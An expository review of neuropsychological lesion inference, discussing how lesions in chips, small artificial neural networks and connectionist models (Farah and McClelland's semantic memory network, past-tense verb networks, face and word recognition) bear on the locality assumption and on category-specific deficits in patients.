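Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the tasks had isolated single operations, for instance by making the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. An earlier thought experiment in Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, supports them. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few that have trouble only with their displays, and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card. Her inference works because the video card's function is to display pictures, whereas the processor has no part whose function is to run *Donkey Kong*.

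Neuropsychologists can't be sure whether reading abstract words corresponds to a component of the brain, as a computer's display does to its video card, or draws on many general-purpose operations, as a computer game does.

### Whether brains are enough like chips

Jonas and Kording list several differences between chips and brains, including redundancy. Forcing a single transistor on stopped all three games in 44% of cases, while most animals can lose a single neuron without noticeable harm. Exceptions include certain neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and one in the fly's visual system. The chip therefore fails Shallice's condition that no single element should have much influence before the lesion. The chip shows that the inference is not a proof, but it gives little idea of how often a stroke in a human brain would produce a misleading pair of deficits.

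The inference is still unsafe in a system with back-ups, because damage to a part may cause no deficit even if the part normally contributes to the task. The brain can also reorganise after an injury so that other regions take over, which the simulated chip cannot do.

The other main difference is that a small team designed the processor over a few years, whereas evolution and learning shaped the brain. A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that this makes the chip a poor comparison. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that people can write games without thinking about transistors, and vice versa. A brain has no such separation. Learning can change behaviour only by gradually changing the neurons and their connections, which should tie these parts more closely to what the animal does.

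The essay cites as evidence cells that respond to one famous person, and experiments that erase particular memories in animals or evoke experiences by stimulating the brain. The cells' responses don't establish that they are dedicated to that person. The experiments are stronger evidence because they change memory or experience by acting on particular cells or places.

The argument explains why we should not expect to find a transistor dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, since nobody adjusted the transistors to improve the game. It also suggests a test, because if origin is what matters, single lesions should be a better guide to what the parts do in a system that developed gradually for one task.

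### A second lesion that repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried single lesions on a system of that kind. They developed a small network to play *Space Invaders* using an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the variants that scored best and altered their connections. The network received 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and chose among six actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people, so it had learned the game only moderately well.

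Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each neuron and each connection, one at a time. Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Removing the neuron also removes that connection, so the larger lesion did less harm than the smaller one.

Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action. Input neuron −4 strongly excites it, and neuron 0's connection to itself holds it down. When that self-connection is cut, the network selects no action too often, so the player sits still and gets shot. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then drives neuron 0 too high.

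Physiologists know a similar phenomenon in cats and humans as the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first. The phenomenon directly violates the locality assumption. Cutting the self-connection leaves the link from neuron −4 undamaged, but that link now has an effect it did not have before.

To take such interactions into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag damaged many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one by one in some order. The Shapley value of part i is

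φᵢ = average over all orders of [score just after restoring i − score just before]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the network scores 100 when intact, 20 with only the self-connection cut, 100 with only the link from neuron −4 cut, and 100 with both cut. Judging by single lesions, the self-connection appears to contribute 80 points and the link nothing. Now start with both cut and restore them one at a time. Restoring the self-connection adds nothing if it comes first and 80 points if it comes second, so its average contribution is 40. Restoring the link lowers the score by 80 points if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is −40. The negative value reflects a harmful influence that no single lesion could show.

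In the real network, the self-connection also had a large positive value and the link from neuron −4 a large negative one, and neuron 0 rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The method takes a lot of computation because n parts can be damaged in 2ⁿ combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders instead of trying every combination. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the approach to trained networks with more complicated outputs, such as images. A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, but not what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag learned what neuron 0 did only by watching the network's activity as it played.

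This network is too small to address the objection about redundancy. But nobody designed it in separate layers, and every connection survived because the network scored well at one game. A gradual origin is evidently not enough to make single lesions reliable evidence.

### Activity as evidence of a unit's job

Recording from a unit can also mislead. For their comparison, Medler and colleagues judged what H5 coded from the inputs that made it active, but a unit's activity does not prove that the rest of the network uses the information. Jonas and Kording found transistors in the chip whose switching depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew from the design that the five they examined were not directly involved in setting the brightness.

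Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared units' activity with their contributions in a network of 36 units that had learned to continue an irregular wave. They again damaged many combinations of units, but this time they calculated each unit's contribution to the output at every moment. One unit's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. For some other units, the contribution tended to fall when the activity rose. A unit's activity alone does not show its contribution, because the contribution also depends on the connections and units that come after it.

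H5's response to "not both … and" might therefore be useful information that the network has a back-up for, or it might be a by-product that the network does not use. Removing H5 alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but removing it together with another unit might. Removing H2 alone spoils 48 of the "not both … and" problems. If removing both H2 and H5 spoiled more than 48, H5 would be helping to solve those problems.

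## Losing a category when one type of information is damaged

Some patients lose most of what they know about animals and plants but can still explain what a briefcase or a compass is. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, reproduced this deficit and its opposite in a network that has no part dedicated to living things. They lesioned groups of units whose functions they had assigned in advance. One group stored what things look like, and the other stored what they do or are for.

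### Patients who lose living things

In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people who had survived herpes encephalitis with damage to both temporal lobes. All four were much worse at identifying living things than objects. Warrington and Shallice read words aloud to two of them, JBR and SBY, and asked for definitions. JBR defined 8% of the living things and 79% of the nonliving ones, and SBY defined 0% and 52%. JBR called a briefcase a "small case used by students to carry papers", but answered "don't know" for "parrot".

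Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described the opposite deficit in two people, VER and YOT, who had had large left-hemisphere strokes. When asked to point to the picture that matched a spoken word, VER was right for 86% of animals, 96% of flowers and 63% of objects. YOT scored 86%, 86% and 67%. YOT also did a task that involves no words, matching different pictures of the same kind of thing, and scored 100% for animals and 69% for objects.

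Warrington and her colleagues suggested a way to explain these deficits without assuming that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately. We tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, but a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Losing visual knowledge would therefore affect living things most, and losing functional knowledge would affect objects most.

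Some exceptions to the split between living and nonliving things support this idea. Warrington and Shallice's patients also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, nonliving things that people may know mostly by sight. One of Warrington and McCarthy's patients had lost knowledge of most nonliving things but still knew about very large outdoor ones, such as bridges and windmills.

Patients with a deficit for living things often don't know nonvisual facts, such as that parrots talk and that people keep them as pets. Someone who had lost only visual knowledge should still know these facts. Silveri and Gainotti's patient identified only 58% of animals from nonvisual descriptions that healthy people found easy, such as the farm animal that bellows and gives milk. One of Farah's own patients did not know which animal provides wool. Patients usually do better on these questions than on questions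 about appearance, but their nonvisual knowledge of living things is seldom intact.

### Counting features in a dictionary

Farah and McClelland first checked whether people define living things by their appearance. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the things on Warrington and Shallice's lists. Half the students underlined every word describing the thing's appearance, and the other half underlined every word describing what it does or is for.

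| | Visual descriptions per definition | Functional descriptions per definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

The definitions supported only half of Warrington's suggestion. Visual descriptions far outnumber functional ones for living things, but they also slightly outnumber them for nonliving things. Farah and McClelland built these ratios into their network anyway, to test whether the ratios were enough to produce both deficits.

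The network has 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. Of the meaning units, 60 are visual and 20 are functional, which roughly matches the overall ratio of 2.9 to 1 in the definitions. Units send activation in both directions within and between these groups, except between names and pictures, which have no direct connection. Activation must therefore pass through the meaning units to get from a picture to a name.

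Farah and McClelland then made up ten living and ten nonliving things. Each was a random pattern over the name and picture units and some of the meaning units, and no single unit stood for a specific property such as stripes or cutting. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units.

Farah and McClelland trained the network to take only a name or a picture and produce the rest of the pattern within ten steps. After each of the 100 passes through the training material, they shrank every weight by 2%. This weight decay spreads what the network learns across many connections instead of a few strong ones, so the network tolerates damage better.

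### Damage to visual and to functional knowledge

Farah and McClelland damaged the network by giving every unit in one group of meaning units the same chance of being destroyed. They did this five times at each level of damage, starting from the intact network each time, and tested the damaged network on naming pictures and on finding the picture for a name. An answer was correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5%.

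| Units destroyed | Living things correct | Nonliving things correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of visual | 86% | 91% |
| 60% of visual | 70% | 88% |
| 80% of visual | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual | 5% | 73% |
| 40% of functional | 100% | 93% |
| 80% of functional | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of functional | 100% | 73% |

Losing nearly all the visual units reduced performance on living things to chance, while the network still got most nonliving things right. Losing nearly all the functional units affected only nonliving things, with 73% correct against 100% for living things. That gap is close in size to the one YOT showed when matching pictures.

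The network with 40% of its visual units destroyed scores 18 points higher on nonliving things than the network with 99% of its functional units destroyed, and 14 points lower on living things. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors, so a single shared resource is a poor explanation for this crossover. The two most severe lesions do not quite produce a crossover, because both leave the score for nonliving things at 73%.

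The lopsided results follow from the feature counts. About 88% of a living thing's features are visual, so losing the rest has little effect. A nonliving thing's features are 58% visual and 42% functional, so either lesion impairs performance.

Farah and McClelland repeated the experiment with four variants of the network. Two had shorter or longer training, one had no weight decay, and one had 40 units of each type, so a visual lesion no longer destroyed three times as many units as a functional one. Every variant showed both deficits, although the one without weight decay was much more fragile. These deficits are more dependable than the one for food words in Hinton and Shallice's network, because Farah and McClelland built the uneven feature counts into the meanings.

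The visual units in this network hold only visual information, and a lesion that destroys them is local. But they hold visual information about every item, living or not, so they are not a seat of knowledge about living things. Local damage can therefore impair a category of knowledge that the damaged part is not dedicated to.

### Why facts about use disappear as well

Farah and McClelland also looked at whether visual damage alone would make functional knowledge of living things hard to retrieve. They destroyed visual units, presented names and pictures, and compared the activity of the undamaged functional units with the correct pattern:

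score = (a · t) / (a₀ · t)

Here t is the correct pattern over the functional units, a is the pattern after damage and a₀ is the pattern before damage, so the intact network scores 1. With 80% of the visual units destroyed, the functional score was 0.70 for living things and 0.84 for nonliving ones. With 99% destroyed, the scores were 0.65 and 0.81.

This happens because the features of an item help keep one another active. On average, a functional feature of a living thing receives support from 16.1 visual features and 1.1 other functional ones, while a functional feature of a nonliving thing receives support from 9.4 visual and 5.7 other functional features. If every supporting feature counted equally, destroying 80% of the visual units would leave the living thing's functional feature with 25% of its support and the nonliving thing's with 50%. The functional units also receive activation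 directly from names and pictures, which helps to explain why the actual scores fell less than this.

Functional knowledge of living things also survived better than visual knowledge, as in most of the patients. After the 80% lesion, the score for living things was 0.40 over all the meaning units, compared with 0.70 over the functional units alone. It's harder to say whether the functional loss is large enough to match the patients' loss, because a score of 0.70 does not translate into a number of correct answers. Farah and McClelland concede that the score is "quite an abstraction" from asking patients questions.

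They also modeled a patient with a stranger deficit, whom McCarthy and Warrington had described in 1988. He could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names. For nonliving things, he scored 98% from pictures and 89% from names. When he heard "rhinoceros", he could say only that it was an animal, but when he saw a picture of one, he said that it was enormous, weighed over a ton and lived in Africa. McCarthy and Warrington proposed that the brain has a separate store of knowledge for each combination of category and type of input, so words and pictures of living things would reach different stores.

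Farah and McClelland got a similar deficit by cutting connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. With 80% of these connections gone, the network found the right picture for 30% of the names of living things and 66% of the names of nonliving things, but it still named every picture correctly. Cutting the rest lowered the score for living things to 0% but raised the score for nonliving things to 80%. The connections left after the first lesion had been sending misleading activation into the visual units, and removing them allowed the functional units to produce more correct matches for nonliving things. The network that played *Space Invaders* also recovered when a second cut reversed the damage from the first.

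This patient failed on the same words from one session to the next. Shallice had proposed that consistent failure means the knowledge itself is gone, and that a problem with access should cause failures that vary. The damaged network also kept failing on the same items, although its store of knowledge was intact, because some items depended more than others on the connections it had lost.

### The dispute over the locality assumption

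Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, used the deficit for living things as one of three arguments against the locality assumption, which is that undamaged parts keep working as before. Under this assumption, if a patient doesn't know where wool comes from, the injury must have damaged functional knowledge as well as visual knowledge. If the patient's functional knowledge of objects is normal, someone who accepts the assumption would then propose a separate store for living things. Without the assumption, damage to visual knowledge is enough to explain the deficit.

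Farah's second case is a deficit of attention. After damage to one parietal lobe, many patients are slow to notice something on the side opposite the damage if a signal has just drawn their attention to the same side as the damage. Under the locality assumption, this suggests that the parietal lobe contains a mechanism for releasing attention from its current location. But the deficit could also arise without such a mechanism if the two sides of space simply compete for attention. Damage would weaken one side, making it harder for that side to regain attention once the other has a head start. In the third case, people no longer knowingly recognise faces but still react to familiar ones in indirect tests. Farah thinks that all three deficits lead to more plausible conclusions without the locality assumption.

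David Plaut replied to Farah in a paper whose title gives his position, *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption* (Plaut, 1994). The functional units in Farah and McClelland's network show how someone could defend that position. After damage to the visual units, each functional unit still adds up its inputs with the same weights and applies the same function to the total. In that sense it works exactly as before, and only its inputs have changed. On this view, the network contradicts the strong modularity hypothesis, the idea that a component can do its job without help from the others.

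The disagreement is about what it means for a part to work as before. If it means that the part follows the same rule, the locality assumption is true of the network. But a part that follows the same rule can still give the wrong answer, so a patient's deficit doesn't show that the part is damaged. If it means that the part produces the same results, the assumption would support inferring damage from a deficit, but it is false of the network. Plaut defends the assumption in the first sense, which is of little use to a clinician.

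Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked exactly how Farah's models violate either locality or information encapsulation, the idea that a module uses only its own information. They did not reject her conclusion, but thought her treatment was too loose for anyone to evaluate it. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, objected that both sides had used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably, and argued for a weak form of modularity.

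A further reply, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), accepts that the assumption is doubtful but denies that this favours distributed representations. Even if each unit stands for one person or object, a network can have feedback, so damage to one unit can disturb others. The reply adds that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption. The reasoning about feedback seems right, since the assumption fails in Farah and McClelland's network because of feedback between visual and functional knowledge. Spreading each item over many units affects how gradually performance declines.

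Farah complained in her reply, *More interactions on the interactive brain* (Farah, 1997), that critics had taken her to mean that modularity never holds, when she had claimed only that it does not always hold. She also distinguished locality from localisation, which people had confused because the words are similar. Visual knowledge in the network is fully localised in 60 units that do nothing else, but the effects of damaging those units are not local.

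How wrong it is to assume that the undamaged parts work normally depends on the size of the lesion. Destroying 20% of the visual units left the functional score at 0.92 for living things and 0.95 for nonliving ones, so a clinician who made this assumption after mild damage would not be far wrong.

### Category deficits from widespread damage

Herpes encephalitis damages particular areas, so it could plausibly destroy one type of information. Alzheimer's disease causes patchy damage over much of the brain, yet some patients with it also have more trouble with one category than another. *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* (Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues, 1998) presents a network built to explain both. Features of the same type lie near one another in it, but categories have no places of their own. A local lesion can therefore remove mostly one type of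 feature, as in Farah and McClelland's network.

The explanation for widespread damage depends mainly on features that tend to occur together. An animal with feathers usually has wings and a beak and lays eggs, so a network can use any of these features to restore the others. Objects have fewer of these clusters and depend more on single distinguishing features, such as the teeth on a saw that a knife lacks.

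In a simplified example, the network recognises an object only if one distinguishing feature survives, but it recognises an animal if at least five of its ten correlated features survive, because the surviving features can restore the rest.

| Features destroyed at random | Objects recognised | Animals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 3% |

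Performance on objects declines steadily, whereas performance on animals changes little at first and then drops sharply. An early-stage patient would seem to have lost objects and a late-stage patient would seem to have lost animals, although the same disease had destroyed features throughout the same system. The early-stage patient does better on both categories, so this is a resource artefact and not a crossover.

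Devlin and colleagues add that patients at the same stage differ from one another because the damage is random. They found that existing patient data were consistent with their predictions about how the two categories decline. Their result goes further than Farah and McClelland's by showing that a deficit for living things need not come from damage in any one place, let alone in a place for living things.

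### Did evolution give animals their own system?

Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton defended the simple explanation in 1998. They argued that quickly recognising predators, prey and edible plants helped our ancestors survive, so evolution gave the brain separate systems for animals and for plants. Knowledge of artefacts uses whatever is left. On this account, the damaged area is a seat of the lost category, and the deficit has the same boundary as the damaged system.

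This account and Farah and McClelland's both predict opposite deficits for living and nonliving things, so finding those deficits doesn't favor either one. The two accounts make different predictions about what else the patient should have lost.

| Test for a patient who has lost animals | If visual knowledge is damaged | If a system for animals is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| What objects look like | Impaired | Intact |
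| What animals do | Impaired, but less than their looks | As impaired as their looks |
| Plants | Usually impaired too | Can be intact |
| Gemstones and fabrics | Impaired | Intact |

Caramazza and Shelton's patient EW supports the evolutionary account on the first three tests. She had lost much of her knowledge of animals, including how they look and other facts about them, but she still knew about fruit and vegetables and knew what objects looked like. The findings on gemstones and fabrics in Warrington and Shallice's report count against the evolutionary account, though one could argue that such things are just unfamiliar.

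Caramazza and Shelton also objected to the dictionary counts, because the students had underlined only what a thing does or is for, which leaves out facts such as where an animal lives or what it eats. When Caramazza and Shelton had people mark every kind of nonsensory information, the ratios of sensory to nonsensory information were nearly equal for living and nonliving things. If those ratios are closer to what people know, the network loses the imbalance that produces its deficits.

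A 2003 review of 79 patients by Erminio Capitani, Caramazza and others came to a similar conclusion. Sixty-one patients had more trouble with living things and 18 with artefacts, and a loss of visual knowledge did not reliably go with trouble with living things. Researchers selected these published cases because they were striking, but selecting for a category deficit should not by itself hide a link with visual knowledge.

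Perhaps the most surprising evidence for an inborn division comes from Farah herself. In 2003 she and Carol Rabinowitz described Adam, a teenager who had suffered brain damage when he was one day old. He knew little about how living things look or about their other properties, but his knowledge of objects was close to normal. If experience alone determined where the brain stores knowledge, undamaged tissue should have been able to store knowledge of living things too. Farah and Rabinowitz concluded that the brain sets aside some tissue for knowledge of living things before any experience.

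The cases of EW and Adam make it doubtful that damage to visual knowledge explains this deficit in every patient. It could still explain the deficit in patients who do worse on questions about how things look than on other facts, and who also struggle with gemstones. The gap between living and nonliving things will look the same in both kinds of patient, so a clinician needs to test several types of fact about several categories to tell them apart.

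### Invented and irregular verbs

Verbs raise the same problem, because patients can lose either irregular past tenses or the ability to form past tenses for new verbs. A speaker can produce "wugged" from the invented verb "wug" without having heard it before, but has to learn that the past tense of "take" is "took". *Problems with tense marking in children with specific language impairment* summarises the words-and-rules account, in which people apply a rule to produce "wugged" but retrieve "took" from memory. David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this division in 1986 with a two-layer network that made no distinction between rule-governed and irregular verbs (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014).

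In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues defended the division with evidence from patients. People with Alzheimer's disease, and people with aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain damage) after injuries towards the back of the brain, did worse on irregular verbs than on regular ones. People with Parkinson's disease did slightly worse on regular ones. That difference was much larger in FCL, a patient with halting speech and damage towards the front of the brain, who got only 20% of regular past tenses right. Ullman and colleagues concluded that memory for words depends on the temporal lobe and that the rule depends on frontal areas and connected structures.

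Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999), in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, explained such deficits with a network that produces the past tense of every verb using units for verbs' sounds and units for their meanings. It has no rule system or separate memory for exceptions. Earlier verb networks, such as Virginia Marchman's, had worked from sound alone. Damage to the sound units impaired performance on invented verbs more than on irregular ones, and damage to the meaning units had the opposite effect.

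Invented and irregular verbs depend on different information. An invented verb has no meaning, so the network can use only its sound and its resemblance to other verbs. For an irregular verb, resemblance is misleading, because "take" sounds like "bake" and suggests "taked". Information that identifies the word solves this problem. The most extreme case is a set of verbs that sound the same but have different past tenses, as in "a bell rang", "someone wrung out a cloth" and "police ringed a building". No procedure could get all three right from sound alone.

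Joanisse later described the theory as proposing one type of mechanism spread over several brain regions, so the location of an injury still matters. A frontal injury may well damage the processing of speech sounds, and a temporal injury the knowledge of meanings, but neither region is dedicated to rules or to exceptions. These deficits also differ from the chance dissociations that Juola and Plunkett found, because damage to sound and damage to meaning have different typical effects.

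### What defenders of the rule replied

Steven Pinker and Ullman objected in 2002 that the network's meaning layer contained no real meanings, only one unit for each verb, much like an entry in a mental dictionary. If they are right, damaging that layer is much like damaging a store of words, which is what the words-and-rules account says these patients have lost. The criticism weakens the claim that meaning in particular supports irregular verbs. It is less of a problem for the claim that regular and irregular verbs share one system, because the network used the same units and connections for both.

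Evidence from patients also casts doubt on the link between meaning and irregular verbs. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* points out that some people lose knowledge of meanings without particular trouble with irregular verbs, and others have trouble with irregular verbs without losing meanings. Researchers followed two patients with semantic dementia, who lost meanings first and had language problems only later, when the damage had spread. *Origins* suggests that the two abilities often fail together because both depend on arbitrary facts about words, which the brain may store in neighbouring areas, and not because one loss causes the other.

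The two kinds of damage in the simulation were not equivalent, because Joanisse and Seidenberg had to add random noise to the meaning units to produce the deficit for irregular verbs. They set out to explain the contrast between irregular and invented verbs, which leaves open why FCL did so badly on regular verbs that he must have known.

Supporters of a single system attribute that problem to pronunciation. Regular past tenses often end in consonant clusters, as in "asked" or "stepped", which are hard for people with halting speech to pronounce. Helen Bird and colleagues reported in 2003 that the advantage for irregular verbs disappeared when they compared regular and irregular forms of similar complexity. Ullman and colleagues replied in 2005 that the opposite deficits remained in their patients after they accounted for frequency, complexity and difficulty of articulation. The two studies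 used different patients and word lists, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Evidence from German and Dutch counts against a rule system in the frontal lobe. *Broca's area and inflectional morphology* reports on speakers of these languages with Broca's aphasia, the halting speech that often follows frontal damage. None had a selective deficit for regular forms, and most had one for irregular forms. If the brain applied the rule in frontal tissue, these patients should have resembled FCL. The paper also describes a single-mechanism network in which damage across the whole system mainly impaired irregular verbs, as in the German patients.

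A more direct test would leave verbs out. If FCL's problem is in processing sounds, he should also struggle to repeat invented nouns and to pronounce words such as "act" and "mist", which end in similar consonant clusters but are not past-tense forms. If he did both normally but still failed on "walked", the case for a separate rule system would be much stronger.

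## Faces, words and objects in patients and vision networks

Face recognition is a much better candidate for an ability with a local seat than the past-tense rule, which nobody has tied to one small piece of tissue. Damage to one area on the underside of the right temporal lobe can abolish face recognition, and brain scans show that the same area responds strongly to faces in healthy people.

### Losing faces and losing words

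Prosopagnosia is the loss of face recognition in someone whose eyesight and intelligence are normal. SM, who injured his head in a car accident at 18, can't recognise any famous people from photographs, but he describes them well when he hears their names, so he still knows who they are. People with prosopagnosia learn to rely on voices, hairstyles, clothes and the way people walk.

Pure alexia is the loss of fluent reading. Patients can still identify single letters, but they read words one letter at a time, so long words take them much longer than short ones.

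Prosopagnosia usually follows damage near the fusiform face area, on the right side of the brain, and pure alexia usually follows damage near the visual word form area, on the left. Opposite deficits after lesions in different, known places are the kind of evidence that Teuber asked for. Imaging supports this evidence, since each area responds about twice as strongly to its preferred category as to others. The simplest conclusion is that the brain recognises faces in one place and words in the other.

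In *Distributed circuits, not circumscribed centers, mediate visual recognition*, Behrmann and Plaut (2013) give several reasons to doubt this conclusion. Damage to other areas, such as the front of the temporal lobe, can also cause prosopagnosia. People with prosopagnosia have some trouble with other things that look alike, including "Greebles", invented figures that psychologists use to study how people tell similar objects apart. People with pure alexia have some trouble with digits and complicated objects. Some right-handed patients have even lost face recognition after damage to the left side of the brain, or reading after damage to the right.

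### Unequal shares in two hemispheres

Behrmann and Plaut propose that both hemispheres help recognise both faces and words, but that the left contributes more to words and the right more to faces. They derive this arrangement from general pressures on a learning brain. Telling apart similar faces or similar words requires fine detail from the centre of the visual field, so both abilities compete for the tissue next to the areas that process central vision. The brain also favours short connections, so representations that work together tend to develop near one another. Reading has to connect words with speech sounds and other aspects of language, which most people process mainly on the left, so it gradually takes over more of the left side. Face recognition then comes to depend more on the right.

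On this account, the right hemisphere should gain its advantage for faces only after a child learns to read. One study tested this by showing faces and words to one side of the visual field at a time, because signals from each side reach the opposite hemisphere first. Adults had a left-hemisphere advantage for words and a right-hemisphere advantage for faces. Children aged 7 to 9 and 11 to 13 had only the advantage for words. The advantage for faces was also greater in better readers, even after the researchers accounted for age, reasoning ability and skill with faces. In adults who never learned to read, the left hemisphere responds more strongly to faces than it does in literate adults, and learning to read reduces that response.

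The account also predicts that a patient who has lost one of the two abilities will tend to have a milder problem with the other. Behrmann and Plaut, in *Bilateral hemispheric representation of words and faces*, tested this in four people with pure alexia and three with prosopagnosia, including EL and SM. None of the alexic patients had reported obvious trouble with faces, and none of the prosopagnosic patients had complained about reading.

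In one experiment, the patients read aloud words of three, five and seven letters. In another, they pressed a key to show whether a string of letters was a real word. The table shows how much longer they took for each extra letter.

| Group | Reading aloud | Judging real words | Judging invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 5 to 8 ms | little or none | little or none |
| Prosopagnosia | 142 ms | 159 ms | 178 ms |
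| Pure alexia | 499 ms | 342 ms | 639 ms |

At these rates, people with prosopagnosia take about 0.6 seconds longer to read a seven-letter word than a three-letter one. People with pure alexia take about two seconds longer, and healthy people take at most about 0.03 seconds longer. Word length affected all seven patients significantly more than their own controls. The patients with pure alexia also had mild but reliable problems with faces.

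General slowness after brain damage is a poor explanation for the reading problem in prosopagnosia. The effect of word length was about 18 times as large in these patients as in their controls, and there is no evidence that they were 18 times slower at everything. All seven patients tapped their fingers at a normal speed.

Additional damage is a more serious possibility. Behrmann and Plaut describe the left hemisphere as structurally intact in all three prosopagnosic patients, but RN's scan also showed widespread shrinkage of the brain. CR had survived a cardiac arrest and an illness that disturbed his whole brain, and SM's injury came from a car crash, which can strain connections far from any visible lesion. Any of the three might have had mild damage to a separate reading system. Three of the four alexic patients had also lost part of their visual field, which could make faces harder to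 see. With only seven patients, it's hard to separate the effects of such damage from those of a shared circuit.

### The objection from clean cases

Tirta Susilo and Bradley Duchaine objected in 2013 that some patients lose the ability to recognise faces or to read without any sign of losing the other. Such patients seem impossible if the two abilities share their circuits. Farah had collected reports of prosopagnosia without alexia and of alexia without prosopagnosia. Another patient, CK, reads badly but recognises faces normally.

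Plaut and Behrmann, in *Response to Susilo and Duchaine*, deny having predicted a second deficit in every patient. They hold that no brain region is dedicated to one category, but that regions are more specialised in some people than in others, partly because people differ in which hemisphere handles language. Patients with a severe deficit in one ability should therefore tend to have a milder deficit in the other, and testing this requires studying the full range of patients.

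An invented example shows how clean cases could arise. Suppose the right hemisphere contributes on average 30% of what people need for reading, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A person whose right hemisphere contributes less than 10% might lose that contribution without any noticeable effect on reading. If contributions are normally distributed, about 5% of people fall into this group. Among 200 people with large right-sided lesions, about ten would then read almost normally, and each could be published as a clean case.

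Plaut and Behrmann also question the clean cases. Researchers did not always test both abilities thoroughly, and patients who have lost both are seldom reported, so nobody knows how rare the exceptions are. Most people with severe recognition problems have damage in the region that includes the fusiform gyrus, whereas CK's scans show thinning further back on both sides and no obvious lesion. He might be an extreme case, or his injury might affect something other than the shared circuit.

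This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with individual patients, because a patient with both deficits supports it and a patient with only one can be explained as falling in the tail of the distribution. Testing it requires choosing patients by the location of their damage and measuring both face recognition and reading in all of them. If faces and words depend on separate systems in opposite hemispheres, damage confined to the right should leave reading intact in nearly everyone. If both hemispheres contribute to both abilities, reading should be somewhat worse on average, and only a minority of patients should read normally. The tests also need to measure reading speed, since a patient can read every word correctly and still be abnormally slow.

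### Imaging, stimulation and surgery

A lesion study can show that a brain area is necessary for an ability, but not that it is sufficient. The best evidence on sufficiency comes from congenital prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty with faces that affects about 2 to 2.5% of people and involves no known injury. In most of the imaging studies that Behrmann and Plaut review, the fusiform face area in these people is normal in size, position and selectivity for faces, even though they recognise faces badly.

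Congenital prosopagnosia may lie in the connections between brain areas. A bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the back of the brain to the front of the temporal lobe is smaller in people with the condition, and the smaller the bundle on the right, the worse they recognise faces. An area that responds most strongly to faces can therefore work normally in someone who can't recognise them, if the rest of the circuit can't use its output. These findings count against an area that recognises faces by itself, but not against an area dedicated to faces that depends on its connections to others.

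After a small operation near the visual word form area, a patient developed pure alexia. The area itself remained anatomically intact, but a bundle of fibres connecting it with earlier visual areas gradually degenerated. From the loss of reading alone, a clinician might have wrongly concluded that the operation had destroyed the word area.

Medical Xpress (2011) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton scanned a person with object agnosia, who could no longer recognise objects although their eyes were undamaged. The researchers concluded that damage to an area critical for object recognition can affect remote parts of the cortex. This is another reason to doubt the locality assumption.

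Magnetic stimulation lets researchers briefly disrupt a brain area and test the same person with and without the disruption. Coslett and Monsul used it in 1994 on a patient who had recovered some reading after pure alexia. Stimulating the right hemisphere disrupted the patient's reading, but stimulating the left did not. The right hemisphere was therefore contributing to reading by then, as Behrmann and Plaut's account would suggest. But the patient may have come to rely on it only after the stroke, and we can't tell how much it contributed before then without an earlier test.

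### One network trained on faces and objects

Researchers can record from an artificial network and then choose where to damage it, which they cannot do with a stroke patient. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* suggests that such experiments could be crucial, because lesions or recordings alone may not be enough.

Most of the vision networks in this research consist mainly of layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image, so it responds wherever a particular pattern occurs. Early filters detect simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to combinations of those patterns.

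Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single network to identify faces and to name objects. Its design reserved no filters for either task. They found the filters that mattered most for each task, removed them and measured the effect on both tasks. The filters had largely separated into one set for faces and another for objects.

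Removing the filters chosen as most important for face recognition is bound to harm it, so the informative result is the effect on object recognition. If both tasks depended on the same filters, the most important ones for faces would usually be important for objects too, and removing them would harm both tasks.

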